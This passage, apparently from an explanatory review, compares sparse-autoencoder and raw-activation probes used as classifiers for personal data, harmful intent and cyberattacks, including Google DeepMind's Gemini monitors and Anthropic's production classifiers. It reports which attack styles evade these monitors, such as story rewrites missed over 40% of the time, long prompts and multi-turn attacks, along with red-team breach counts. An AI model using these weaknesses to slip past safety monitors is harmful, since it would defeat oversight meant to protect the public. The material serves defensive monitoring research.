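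Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. Goodfire used the method that worked best for each kind of input, a random forest for SAE features and XGBoost for raw activations. It also tested a random forest on raw activations, attention probes on both kinds of input, and DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that it fine-tuned for the task.

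The main measure was recall, because a missed address is worse than a false alarm. The detector scored an exact match if it marked precisely the right tokens, and a partial match if it marked at least half of them as personal data of any kind.

The SAE probe had higher recall than every other probe when detecting personal data in real English and Japanese messages. The tree-based probes on raw activations lost much more recall between the artificial and the real data. Attention probes lost less than the tree-based probes but still did worse than the SAE probe. The fine-tuned DeBERTa, which used no interpretability, equalled the SAE probe on exact matches and was the best detector on partial matches.

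The SAE probe's advantage also depended on language. In a separate comparison on artificial data, SAE features did better than raw activations on Japanese alone and on Japanese and English combined, but not on English alone. When Goodfire deliberately mislabelled some of the personal data in training, SAE probes generally did better even in English.

### How far the Rakuten result goes

The choice of classifier may have favoured the SAE. A decision tree tests one input at a time, so it works best when individual inputs correspond to concepts, which raw activations rarely do. Suppose a token is personal data whenever the sum of two raw activations, x₁ + x₂, is above 1. A linear probe can express this rule with two equal weights, but a tree has to approximate it with many separate tests on x₁ and x₂. If the SAE has a feature that fires exactly when the sum is above 1, the tree needs only one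 test.

Goodfire tried logistic regression on raw activations and found that XGBoost worked better, but it doesn't state which data it used for the comparison. It also reports no result for a plain linear probe on real messages. If it compared them on artificial messages, it may have rejected a simpler probe that would have transferred better to real ones. This is plausible because the attention probes transferred better than the tree-based ones.

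When prompted to find the personal data, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the model's activations contain information that is hard to obtain by prompting. However, the probe had training examples for the task and the prompted model did not. Fine-tuned DeBERTa, which doesn't use Llama's activations, did about as well as the probe, so much of the improvement may come from the examples.

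The claimed cost savings are easier to accept. Goodfire estimates that the probe costs about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. A raw-activation probe on the same small model would save about as much.

Goodfire also describes the probe's features as very interpretable but publishes no results to support this, so readers can't tell whether the feature descriptions are accurate or would help anyone check a decision. Rakuten's deployment of the SAE probe shows that such a detector can work in a real product, but the reported evidence covers the probe's accuracy and cost, not its interpretability.

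### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Smith and colleagues | Tillman and Mossing | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Harmful intent | Harassment and violence | Four kinds of personal data |
| What the probe judges | Whole prompt | Whole passage | Each token |
| SAE features available to the probe | 1 to 50 | 1,000 | 32,768 |
| Main raw-activation baseline | Linear probe | Linear probe on the last token | Decision trees and attention probes |
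| Unfamiliar data | New sources and jailbreaks | New languages or formats | Real messages instead of artificial ones |
| Better on unfamiliar data | Raw activations | Raw activations in two of four tests | SAE features |

Differences in pooling explain much of the disagreement on familiar data, but not Goodfire's result, since all the probes there judged individual tokens.

The number of features could matter more. Smith and colleagues allowed at most 50, but their probe on the SAE's full reconstruction lost only 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar data. Goodfire's random forest could use every feature. A classifier may need a large set of features to keep most of the information it relies on, which is a problem for anyone who wants a monitor that people can inspect.

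The kind of concept probably matters too. An email address has a recognisable form, and an SAE may well learn a feature for it, whereas harmful intent depends on what the user wants and what the model would be helping with. Smith and colleagues noticed that Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes also did better on simple concepts for which the SAE had one highly relevant feature.

The two results on languages may not conflict. Tillman and Mossing trained on English and tested on other languages, where a feature that fires only on English is useless. Goodfire's data covered both English and Japanese, so its classifier could also give weight to Japanese features. Llama 3.1 also doesn't officially support Japanese, and Goodfire suggests that this may have helped the SAE probe, since most earlier comparisons used English.

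Goodfire also suggests that its SAE's smaller size may have helped. The SAE had eight times as many features as the activation has entries, whereas most earlier studies used about 32 times as many. Smaller SAEs split each concept into fewer features, so a classifier trained on limited data has fewer to find. But the SAE that Goodfire used only for Japanese had the larger ratio, and its features also did better than raw activations. That comparison used familiar data, so it doesn't rule out an effect of size on unfamiliar data.

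Weak baselines remain a simpler explanation. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, their post about the 113 datasets, Subhash and Josh write that they were repeatedly misled by promising SAE results, which disappeared each time they worked hard enough on an alternative. Goodfire tested many settings and several attention probe designs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

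### New combinations of familiar concepts

Raw-activation probes may also have a weakness that these tests did not expose. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, as in the weapons request hidden in code.

They model an activation x as a sum of concept directions, x = Wc, where c lists how strongly each concept is present. If there are more concepts than entries in x, no linear formula can recover every concept exactly, but a non-linear method can if few concepts are present at once. For a million concepts with 100 present at a time, they calculate that a non-linear method needs activations with about 920 entries and a linear one about 20,000. Activations in many models have around 4,000. A linear probe can therefore work well on the combinations of concepts in its training data and fail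 on others, even if the model represents every concept as a direction.

An SAE is non-linear, so it could in principle do better. The researchers tested this on artificial data with known concepts. They trained classifiers on some combinations and tested them on combinations they had held back. As a best case, they took the true concept directions and searched for the sparsest good reconstruction of each activation separately, by minimising

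½‖x − Wh‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

over the list h. A classifier on these values was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the task was solvable. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

The SAE's encoder computes its features in one quick step, and the researchers had suspected that this shortcut caused the SAE's poor results. Replacing it with a slower search while keeping the SAE's learned directions hardly helped, because the directions themselves were wrong. When the researchers learned the directions by an older method instead, accuracy on new combinations reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more than 500 concepts, the older method also failed to find good directions.

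This supports Smith and colleagues' suggestion that distorted or missing features are part of the problem. The evidence from real models is weaker. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8%, raw activations 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. Those tasks did not test new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations in natural text.

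### Google DeepMind's monitors for cyberattacks

Four researchers worked on both the harmful-intent study and the probes that informed Gemini's cyberattack monitors. Kramár and colleagues used raw activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and did not test SAE probes. Their results show how much a raw-activation probe's design matters when the data changes.

The next table compares four of their classifiers. The selected probe, which averages scores over windows of ten tokens, also uses a small neural network and attention. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the request. None of these probes had trained on long prompts.

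| Error | Linear probe, mean over tokens | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
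| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe that averages over every token was nearly useless on long prompts, which can run to about a million tokens. The excellent results from the linear probe in the harmful-intent study therefore don't show that all linear probes work well. Training on long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, but changing how the probe pools tokens fixed most of the problem without it. However, some probes that kept only the highest score flagged 44% or even 82% of long harmless prompts.

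No classifier was good at detecting attacks rewritten as stories. The selected probe missed more than 40% of them, so a determined attacker would soon succeed. Many of the differences between the better classifiers are within the margin of error.

A false-positive rate of 0.7% is too high for automatic blocking. If one short request in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of the requests that the selected probe flagged would be attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the probe with a language model. They use the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and Gemini classifies the requests in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were again wide. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

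### Anthropic's production classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an Anthropic system that also uses a raw-activation probe followed by a language model. The linear probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

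Training such a probe is tricky because a conversation may start harmlessly and turn dangerous later, while the annotation covers the whole exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe to suspect the harmless beginning. Anthropic instead weights the error at each token t by

wₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sᵤ)

where sₜ is the probe's smoothed score at that token and the sum runs over all tokens u. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can call the beginning harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, which matters because a single alarm can stop the reply.

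Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The next table compares the system with Anthropic's earlier designs. People attacked each design by trying to get detailed answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious breach if it worked on more than five of the eight target questions.

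| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious breaches | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

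The system uses about 40 times less compute than one classifier for the whole exchange, but the gain in security is less certain. Testing found one breach in 198,000 attempts. At the breach rate of the system with two language models, that many attempts would have produced fewer than two breaches on average, so the result is not clear evidence of an improvement. The system's recall on real traffic is also unknown, because nobody knows how many real attacks it missed.

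The probe seems to have benefits besides its low cost. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attempts to break the classifiers, its mistakes overlapped less with the language model's than two language models' mistakes did with each other, so combining the probe with the language model caught more attacks. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the language models did.

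Anthropic mentions SAE classifiers only as related work, so neither company has published a test of whether SAE features would improve its production monitor. Using SAE features need not take much computation. Tillman and Mossing point out that a JumpReLU SAE can compute each feature independently, so a probe with 20 features needs only about 20 times the arithmetic of a linear probe on the same layer, which is still very little. Matching Anthropic's design would be harder, because its probe performed best when it used every layer, and an SAE version would need a trained SAE for each one.
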